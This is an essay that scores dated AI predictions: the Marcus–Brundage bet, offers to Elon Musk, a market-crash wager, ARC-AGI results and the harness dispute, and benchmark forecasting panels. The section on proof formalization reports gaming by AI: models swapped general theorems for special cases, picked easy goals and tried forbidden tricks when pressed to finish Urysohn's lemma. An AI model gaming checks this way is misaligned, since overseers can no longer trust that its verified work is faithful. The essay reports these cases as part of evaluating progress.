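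According to a footnote, both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, which weakens the 91% figure for Brundage too. The result only decides who chooses where the $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage values a dollar for his own charity as much as a dollar in his pocket, and a dollar for Marcus's charity at 80 cents. He pays $20,000 either way, and gets $22,000 of value if he wins and $17,600 if he loses, so he needs only a 55% chance of winning to break even. His break-even chance is 91% only if he places no value on money for Marcus's charity.

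Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025, based on 54 forecasters. If Marcus wins and Brundage really believed he had a 91% chance, Brundage's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.83. The Metaculus forecast came before every model released in 2025 and 2026.

At the end of 2025, after the first year, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". With the count anywhere from none to four, much depends on the judges, whom nobody has publicly named.

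### Turning proofs into a form that computers can check

The task with the strongest evidence in its favour is converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A published proof skips steps that its readers can fill in. To formalize it, someone must rewrite every definition, statement and step in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. They must also formalize any results the proof relies on that aren't in mathlib, the shared library where mathematicians collect finished work.

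The bet originally covered "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature". Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about this and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge. A footnote gives the narrower test that resulted. The AI must formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs may quote only results that are already in formal libraries or can be reached from there by reading a limited number of extra pages. That number is listed as to be announced.

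Marcus and Brundage called this a softening, but the AI must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and it would need to succeed on nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing.

Automatic formalization has progressed fast. Josef Urban, who has worked on it since 2014, conservatively estimated that year that it would take 25 years to become usable. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, described AI models formalizing much of a standard topology textbook in two weeks, on a subscription costing about $100. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covered all 39 sections of the same material in a different proof language, with no gaps. The work was about 83% automated, and people stepped in mainly to correct the model's bad habits, such as picking easy goals.

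The largest of these textbook projects also most closely resembles the terms of the bet. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, set thousands of copies of Claude to work on a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. The system formalized all 340 definitions and theorems they chose as targets in one week, for about $100,000, a tenth of the bet's computing budget. They picked a book that needs little beyond what mathlib already contains, which is roughly the condition Litt and Davis settled on.

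Research papers are harder to formalize than textbooks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) produced proofs, checked in Lean, of the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven needed no assumptions beyond those built into Lean. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tested a system on 20 papers, the same number as in the bet, but all were on mathematical optimization. *AIProver* (2026) cites a larger project, Anthropic's complete formalization of Fermat's last theorem, whose proof rests on a great deal of earlier mathematics.

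Other results are less encouraging. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 3 of 21 formal problems, or 7 when it wrote an ordinary proof first. The models in that study often had a plausible plan but could not complete the Lean proof. The setup was much smaller than one with thousands of cooperating agents, so the result is better evidence about single attempts than about the best available system. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) found that success on 341 advanced tasks depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and intermediate results. The unannounced page limit is therefore important, because with a low limit most of the groundwork would already be in the library.

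The judges cannot rely on the checker alone, because a proof can pass and still prove the wrong statement. Urban's models sometimes replaced a general theorem with a special case. When he told the system to work only on finishing one famous result, Urysohn's lemma, it began trying tricks that his rules normally forbade. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved a problem in one go, but still warns that a valid proof does not guarantee a faithful translation. Mathematicians would therefore need to read the final statements of all 20 papers.

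The original papers can also be wrong. *Beyond the Library* exposed a gap in a published proof, and the bet's terms don't cover the case where one of the 20 papers contains an error that no one can repair. Even so, AI looks likely to succeed by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage listed this task among the four that push the most proficient humans to their limits, yet AI seems closer to doing it than to doing some of the tasks they expected ordinary adults to manage.

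### Ten thousand lines without a bug

The coding task requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert. Models can already produce that much code, so the hard part is making it bug-free. A programmer who averages one mistake per 1,000 lines has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of writing 10,000 lines with none. At one mistake per 10,000 lines, the chance is only 37%. Nearly all human programmers would fail the task if it were read literally, so the judges will probably have to decide which bugs matter.

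The task also excludes programs that glue together code from existing libraries. Gloeckle and colleagues describe two large AI-written projects that met a similar objection. Critics said one, a web browser, relied heavily on open-source projects. They criticized the other, a C compiler, for using the existing compiler GCC in part of its Linux demonstration.

The textbook project is probably better evidence for Brundage. It produced about 130,000 lines of Lean from a book written in ordinary mathematical English, and the checker verified every proof. But a theorem has an exact standard of correctness, while a shop owner who asks for a booking system may forget to mention refunds, and the AI has to identify the missing requirement. Each Lean proof can also be checked separately, while parts of an ordinary program can work alone but fail when combined.

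### Films, novels, biographies, briefs and games

Two tasks require the AI to understand a film or novel that is new to it, without reading reviews, because the web is full of plot summaries. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, but the film dates from 1924, so the model's training data might have included descriptions of it. The bet also requires the AI to know when to laugh and to summarize the film without inventing anything.

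*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a task close to the bet's test for novels. It used pairs of nearly identical statements about 67 recently published novels, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, got 56% of the pairs right, on a task that human readers found easy. This is strong evidence against the models of 2024 but weak evidence about those of 2026. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would manage the task on novels before 2030.

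The biography and legal brief tasks both forbid invented facts, though a biography fails only if the inventions are "obvious". The bet is about AI systems, so a system may check every case in a brief against a legal database before anyone reads it. Lawyers still file briefs with invented cases, and Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected hundreds of examples in a public database. His examples show that careless use is common, but not how often the best system fails, because he doesn't collect briefs with only real cases.

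Biographies must also match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. A system that searches the web can gather the facts, so the prose may be harder. In *AI #190*, an October 2026 issue of a weekly review of AI news, Zvi summarized one entry as "Writing still needs work."

The last of the everyday tasks is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and then solve original puzzles in it. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a famous game from the 1990s, but took about 800 hours. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well models learn small unfamiliar games, the best comparable score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. Commercial games are longer, and many require fast reactions, so these scores make success more plausible but don't establish it.

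### Why the prize-level tasks decide the bet

In the remaining three tasks, the AI has to write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and non-fiction books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", each with little or no human involvement.

Science is the most promising of these for Brundage. AIProver refers to OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes conjecture, a problem about the equations of fluid flow. In July 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved another century-old problem. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges may doubt that solving an old problem is "paradigm-shifting" if the field's methods stay the same. They must also decide how much human involvement to allow. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the developers of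 AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but people had chosen the problem and designed the program to solve it.

There is less evidence that AI can do the literary tasks. In August, a forecaster checked her predictions for the year in *Hurtling through 2026*. Her most demanding test for interactive fiction required AI to write, from a one-paragraph prompt, a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the admired game *Counterfeit Monkey*, or an equally ambitious visual novel. The two AI models she consulted both rated this test, which is easier than writing a Pulitzer-level novel, "pretty clearly not met yet".

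Brundage wins if AI does eight of the ten tasks, so even if it does all of the other seven, it must also do one of the three prize-level tasks. If it fails at one of the seven, it must do two of the three, and if it fails at two, it must do all three. If AI has a 90% chance at each of the seven and a 20% chance at each prize-level task, and the results are independent, Brundage would win about 27% of the time. To reach the 91% that his odds imply, AI would need about an 89% chance at every task, including Nobel-level discoveries.

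The results are correlated, since an AI that could write a great novel could probably write a legal brief too. The correlation helps Brundage if very general AI arrives before 2028 and hurts him otherwise.

*Miles Brundage*, a wiki page, reprints a comment in which Scott Alexander agreed with Tamay Besiroglu and others that Brundage had "let Gary off too easily". Alexander thought that Marcus's public statements made modern AI sound like mostly hype, while the bet concerned Nobel-level discoveries. He worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 and Marcus would still win because it had not written a Pulitzer-level book. That could happen only if AI also failed at two or more other tasks, because the rule allows two failures, such as the book and a screenplay. Alexander's broader complaint is sound, because Marcus could win the bet even if AI did seven of the ten things on the list,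 and most people would not call that mostly hype.

### The offers to Elon Musk

Marcus had been looking for someone to bet against since May 2022, when Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against this. He listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029: understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and formalize arbitrary proofs. Musk would win if AI could do three of them.

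In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) described how the stake reached $500,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's money, and others added the rest. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on a website for long-term wagers. Musk did not answer. The terms still needed work, since they named no judge and "in 2029" could mean the first day of the year or the last.

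In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh soon raised the stake to $10 million. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no reply.

Musk's forecast failed on any strict reading. Marcus pointed out that he could refute it with just one kind of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast "mostly false" but added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. If "probably" meant 70%, Musk's Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the score for a 50% forecast. By December 2025, Musk was predicting AGI as soon as 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts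 AGI by 2026* (2025).

### Whether Marcus raised the bar

Many of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet come from the lists that Marcus wrote for Musk. The table shows which tasks he kept.

| Task | 2022 offer | April 2024 list | Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understand a novel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | No | Yes |
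| Formalize proofs | Yes | No | Yes, later narrowed |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | Yes, coffee or breakfast | No |
| Learn a new video game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write biographies and obituaries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write legal briefs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel levels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving, cleaning, childcare and other physical tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Needed for AI to succeed | 3 of 5 in 2029 | No pass mark | 8 of 10 by the end of 2027 |

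If by the end of 2027 AI can understand films and novels and formalize proofs, but do nothing else on these lists, Musk would have been right about AGI by the 2022 standard, but AI would be five tasks short of the standard in the Brundage bet. In that sense the bar rose a great deal in two and a half years, from 60% of a list with no prize-level tasks to 80% of a list with three.

Marcus wrote the prize-level items in 2024 to test Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any one human, and comparing AI with the best humans is a fair test of that claim. The bet reused those items to test generality, but they require more than generality, since almost no human could pass them. A commenter on the bet made this point and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. But Brundage accepted the terms, so Marcus did not change the standard on him.

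The new list is also easier for AI in some ways. It has no physical tasks, narrows the test for proofs, and allows some tailoring. By contrast, Marcus had added to the 2022 offer in June 2024 that a single system must pass three of the tests. He never withdrew the 2022 prediction, so anyone can still score it. The Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. In *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE* (July 2026), the podcast host Liron Shapira promised to "demolish" the 2022 predictions, three years before they fall due.

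Marcus thinks other people have lowered the standard for AGI. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many settings, "rather than success on fixed or curated task batteries". That argument fits awkwardly with the bet, in which Marcus accepted eight successes on a list of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The judges can choose new films, games and papers, so the tasks are harder to prepare for than a fixed benchmark. But if AI passes, Marcus can't consistently dismiss the result as success on a curated list.

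### What an unanswered offer shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. But Musk had other reasons to ignore them. A reader told Marcus that a million dollars should hardly matter to someone so rich. In a prediction market about the 2024 offer, 93% of participants, including Marcus, expected Musk not to accept. Marcus said he would not have accepted in Musk's place.

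Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast, because he would probably have ignored the offer either way. Suppose he would have ignored it 95% of the time if he believed the forecast and 99% of the time if he did not. His silence then multiplies the odds that he did not believe it by only 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95). Musk also challenged Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, to a coding contest against the next model from Musk's company, and Karpathy declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk challenges Karpathy to an AI coding showdown*. That refusal doesn't show that Karpathy secretly expected the model to win.

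An offer does commit the person who makes it. By proposing even odds in 2022, Marcus showed that he thought he had at least a 50% chance of winning, assuming he would have paid. Offers also attract attention, which is sometimes their main purpose. In February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer proposed a three-year bet in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He wrote in the subtitle that betting was "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". He also wrote that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone could show him the results now, so a bet that settles in three years is a concession to the forecasters he was criticizing.

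### A bet on a market crash

The open bet with the clearest terms here is about money. In 2025 a forum user called Remmelt, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered to bet that the AI market would crash. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, he proposed to pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. He described this as a 12.5% chance of a crash, although he would break even at 11%. Elsewhere he had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year.

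Commenters thought Remmelt's odds made him look optimistic about AI. One replied that a sensible bettor offers the odds most favorable to himself that someone else will accept, rather than odds that match his own belief. Asked why his odds were so poor, Remmelt gave the same reason: "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it."

Another user, Abramovitch, accepted at better odds for himself, staking $25,000 against Remmelt's $5,000. Remmelt now needed a 17% chance of a crash to break even, and Abramovitch needed an 83% chance of no crash. They defined a crash as any two of these three events:

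- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the last of 2026.

Anyone can check these figures in company statements or credible news reports, so the bet hardly needs a judge. Remmelt has almost certainly lost. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of that year, and Zvi reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 42 times the threshold for a whole year. Even if Nvidia's sales collapsed in the last quarter, only one of the three conditions would be met.

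The criteria are clear partly because they are narrow. Abramovitch would still win if share prices fell by half while revenue kept growing. Remmelt wanted to measure customers' spending and investment instead of share prices, because he hoped a crash would weaken AI companies enough for campaigners to restrict them. The outcome doesn't depend on how general language models are. A skeptic about generality could have taken Abramovitch's side, since customers may pay billions for a coding assistant that is useless at anything new.

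## ARC, a benchmark built to test whether models handle new problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a test that a computer can grade, whereas Marcus's lists of tasks need judges to interpret them. He published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that people can solve without practice and that, as far as he knew, no existing AI method could approach. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize has since released two more versions of the benchmark and now calls the original ARC-AGI-1.

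### One puzzle

Chollet described ARC's format in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows the solver pairs of coloured grids, usually three or four. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell.

In one of the paper's puzzles, the rule is to copy the most common shape. Suppose the first example contains four crosses, two squares and an L, and the answer is a single cross. The rule could be "copy the cross" or "copy the shape nearest the top". The second example contains five L's and three crosses, with a cross at the top, and the answer is an L. That rules out both guesses, but "copy the most common shape" still fits. The solver then counts the shapes in the new grid and draws the most common one.

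An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets three attempts. A typical grid has about 90 cells, each of which can be any of ten colours. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because there are about 10⁹⁰ possible answers even if the solver knows the grid's size.

### Why memorized patterns should not help

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen before. By that definition, a high score at chess or on a school exam is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach it with enough training data. He designed ARC so that practice would not help, giving each puzzle its own rule. He avoided producing the puzzles with a single program, since a developer who worked out how the program operated could solve them all. He also kept 200 puzzles private, so that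 neither the AI nor its developer could prepare for them.

The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. A solver must understand that objects still exist when covered, count to about ten, and recognize symmetry. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world, so a model trained on text from across the internet should have little advantage over a child.

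Chollet also listed weaknesses in ARC. Some puzzles might resemble one another enough for a program to find a shortcut, and nobody had shown that a high score predicted success at anything else. He called it a work in progress and suggested that a better version would let the solver interact with the puzzle and learn from feedback.

### What Chollet said before the results

In the 2019 paper, Chollet suggested solving ARC by program synthesis, in which software searches through combinations of simple operations ("find the objects", "count them", "keep the largest") for a short program that reproduces all the examples. He also speculated that a system that reached human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations.

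Chollet was more specific about language models in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a June 2024 podcast episode in which Dwarkesh Patel questioned him. He described a language model as a memory that stores millions of small programs and fetches one that fits the prompt. In his view, a larger model stores more programs, which makes it more skillful and useful but no more intelligent. He said language models could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by three or five places, because those shifts are common online, but would fail with a shift of nine. Models trained to reason now handle any shift.

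This criticism applied to language models that answer from memory. Chollet was much more hopeful about language models combined with search or with learning during the test. Jack Cole, a competitor, had reached about 35% on ARC by training a small model further on each test puzzle before it answered. Without that step, Chollet said, such a model got 1% or 2%. He expected the eventual winner to combine program search with a neural network that suggests which programs to try, and said something like this would solve ARC.

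Patel asked whether the biggest model available in a year could score 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%" by then. Patel then asked whether a multimodal model scoring 80% would mean that AI was on track for general intelligence. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", as long as its developers had not trained it to anticipate the test, for instance on hundreds of millions of similar puzzles. Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve.

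In the interview, Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024. The forecast comes due in June 2029, and official job statistics could settle it once someone chose a country and a definition of "software engineer". The result would be weak evidence about his theory, though, because he also told Patel that memorization alone could automate almost any job that doesn't change.

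ARC Prize (2024) made bolder claims in its launch announcement, published the same day. It described ARC-AGI as the only AI test that measures general intelligence, and as "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". It also rejected the proponents' main idea, writing that "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills."

### o3 passes the first version

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model trained to reason. On 100 puzzles that had never been public, o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o had scored 5%, and the people Chollet had tested averaged about 85%. ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle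 it had paid people.

The preview used the extra computing to make more attempts at each puzzle, with 6 in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the other. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in both settings, based on ARC Prize's token counts.

The higher score passed Patel's 80% mark six months into the year he had allowed. The lower score did not, but he had asked about the biggest model and set no limit on cost. It is less certain whether o3 met Chollet's condition about training. OpenAI had trained the preview on about 300 of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. The 2019 rules let solvers use all 400, and 300 is far fewer than the hundreds of millions that Chollet had called cheating. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. ARC Prize reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

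Chollet quickly and publicly changed his mind. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, that this was a genuine breakthrough, and that everyone would have to change their intuitions about AI. He thought the o-series had fixed the main defect of language models, which was that they couldn't combine what they knew into something new while working on a problem. In 2025 he told Patel that he now expected AGI in about five years, down from about ten.

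He still denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. Based on early tests, he also forecast that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% with no training.

### Whether o3 was a language model

Chollet's June 2024 forecast was right if o3 was not a language model in his sense, and wrong if it was. The Decoder reported his later argument that GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the older kind, reached only about 10% on ARC. Reading "pretty skeptical" as a 15% chance gives him a Brier score of 0.02 if o3 doesn't count as a language model and 0.72 if it does.

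Chollet has a reasonable case for excluding o3. He had described models that fetch a stored answer, and he thought o3 instead searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model judging them. That would make it a form of the guided search he had recommended. But he admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. He also noted that, unlike the system he had proposed, o3 wrote its programs in ordinary language, so it could not check them by running them. It also depended, he said, on examples of reasoning written by people.

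The interview contains better evidence for counting it. Patel described friends who expected general intelligence within a few years but agreed that scale alone was not enough. They thought developers would add the missing ability fairly easily, by rewarding a model for reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet called this "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained this way, and o3 followed three months after that. Patel's friends were right about both the method and the speed.

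Chollet's forecast was wrong, because most people listening in June 2024 would have counted OpenAI's next text-writing model as an LLM. His theory that scaling up the older kind of model would not solve ARC held up well, though many proponents had expected scaling to work.

ARC Prize's own hypothesis, that AGI would need new ideas, is harder to test. Its *3-Month Update* (2024) described the competition as a bet of over $1 million on that hypothesis. After o3, Chollet wrote that "Further progress is about new ideas." A larger GPT-4 that passed ARC would have refuted the hypothesis, but almost any other success could confirm it, because the winners would have done something that GPT-4's developers had not.

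### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but used puzzles that were harder for AI. Leading models, including the released o3, scored about 3% in May 2025, so Chollet's forecast of under 30% held easily, though he had tested a different version of o3. By July 2026 the best score was 92.5%.

Specialized training can also produce high scores on grid puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that the company trained only on ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, but only about 17% in the second. The model can do only grid puzzles, so its score doesn't show general intelligence. The company reported the result itself, and it isn't directly comparable with o3's score on unpublished puzzles. Still, it confirms Chollet's 2019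 worry about shortcuts and suggests that the second version blocked some of them.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must try moves, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two earlier versions as measuring "passive" problem-solving. ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs. People could solve every game, and the best AI score at release was 0.50%.

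ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, gives two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. With the setup that scored 99.9%, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation, which it used to plan its moves. That behaviour doesn't fit Chollet's 2024 description of language models as memories that only fetch stored programs.

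| Date | Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, within the spending limit | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Leading models | About 3% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best model | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at release | 0.50% |
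| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Astra's scores may already be out of date. Zvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, a later issue of his newsletter.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A game can take many turns, and the harness controls what the model remembers from one turn to the next. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

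OpenAI had complained about the Standard arrangement before Astra came out. In July, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled its GPT-5.6 models' scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

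Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the main objection, that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. A benchmark that compares companies needs the same conditions for all of them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes further and gives the harness too much credit. The features OpenAI described store and shorten the model's own reasoning. They don't tell it the rules of an unfamiliar game, and human players also remember their earlier thoughts.

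Scores at different reasoning settings support OpenAI's explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at the medium setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. The maximum-effort run also cost about $17,000 with the Adapter, against $26,000 without it. The Standard harness probably made Astra work out the same things repeatedly. If Astra had been unable to work out the games, remembering its earlier reasoning would probably not have raised its score this much.

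The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing companies' models, and the 99.9% score is better evidence of what an AI system can do. A skeptic whose claim was about bare models can cite the 62.7% score. Both scores conflict with the 2024 claim that modern AI cannot adapt to new problems.

### A moved goalpost or a planned series

Critics could accuse ARC's organizers, like other skeptics, of raising the standard whenever AI comes close to meeting it. Each time AI has come close to passing, ARC Prize has had a harder version ready and has denied that passing proves general intelligence. The organizers had put "AGI" in the benchmark's name, and in June 2024 ARC Prize advertised it as the only test of general intelligence. After o3, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI was not an "acid test" for AGI, and in January 2025 he wrote that people did not appreciate how simple the first version had been.

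But Chollet had planned new versions well before any model passed. In 2019 he promised to keep adding puzzles and suggested an interactive format, which ARC-AGI-3 later adopted. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, when language models scored about zero. In the June 2024 interview he said that a second version was coming and that a solution would probably be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI. By the time ARC Prize announced o3's result, it had started the third version. When Astra reached 99.9%, ARC Prize said again that this was not proof of AGI, because closed, predictable games leave out much of the real world's complexity.

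Critics can draw a better argument from the 2019 paper than from the new versions. If Chollet's speculation there had been right, o3 should have been able to learn many human tasks from a few demonstrations, since it matched the average person's score. But Chollet concluded that o3 still differed fundamentally from human intelligence. So the speculation was wrong, and he had warned that his claims "may well prove fully incorrect". Either a system can pass the first version without the ability that Chollet meant it to measure, or he expected too much from that ability.

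The record suggests that ARC's versions were planned as a series, but that some of the advertising changed what a pass was supposed to prove. Chollet's statements on that point were mostly consistent. ARC Prize's launch page made the benchmark sound more decisive than he did in an interview the same day, and readers who believed the page had good reason to feel misled after o3's results.

Another problem is that the series has no planned end, so no single pass can refute the people who run it. After o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) likewise described its aim as shrinking this gap between people and AI toward zero. Chollet's rule requires him to keep finding such tasks or concede. But it sets no deadline for finding the next one, so someone can always say that a better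 puzzle is on the way.

How long each version lasted is easier to check. It took about five years for a model to match the average person on ARC-AGI-1. Models reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 within sixteen months of its release, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, using the more generous harness, in under six. The five-year figure exaggerates the speed-up because few researchers worked on ARC before the prize. Knoop told Patel that hardly anyone he asked had heard of ARC.

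## How forecasting panels and AI optimists did on dated questions

Like skeptics, forecasting panels and leading figures at AI companies have made dated predictions about AI. Research groups asked panels of experts and practised forecasters for numerical forecasts, while people at the companies named deadlines in talks and posts. Most of the panels' questions specified a date, a test and someone to judge the result, so anyone can score the answers, but the people at the companies usually gave only a date.

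### The early panels and the mathematics benchmarks

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu later used two of these benchmarks in their bet, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a score counted only if researchers or a company had published it. A model could write out its working but not train on the test questions, and Steinhardt ruled on unclear cases.

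Forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it rose to 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model got about 68%. They had given both results almost no probability. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video-recognition benchmark, but too high on a fourth benchmark, which tests whether a program still recognizes pictures altered to fool it. Only the fourth measured reliability, where Marcus expected AI to lag, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for his view.

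Bad luck made the MATH forecast look worse, because Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. A day's delay would have moved it into the second year. But carelessness among Hypermind's forecasters doesn't explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They thought there was about a 75% chance that it would still be below 50.3%. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that anyone expected 50% by 2025. One reader pointed out, as Barnett did after Minerva, that researchers had tried few models on the problems.

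Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year and did well. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged the forecasters on Metaculus slightly better than himself, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. He had also written down his reasons, so he could check those too. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more text. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that people who had taken in the first year's surprise could forecast the next year reasonably well.

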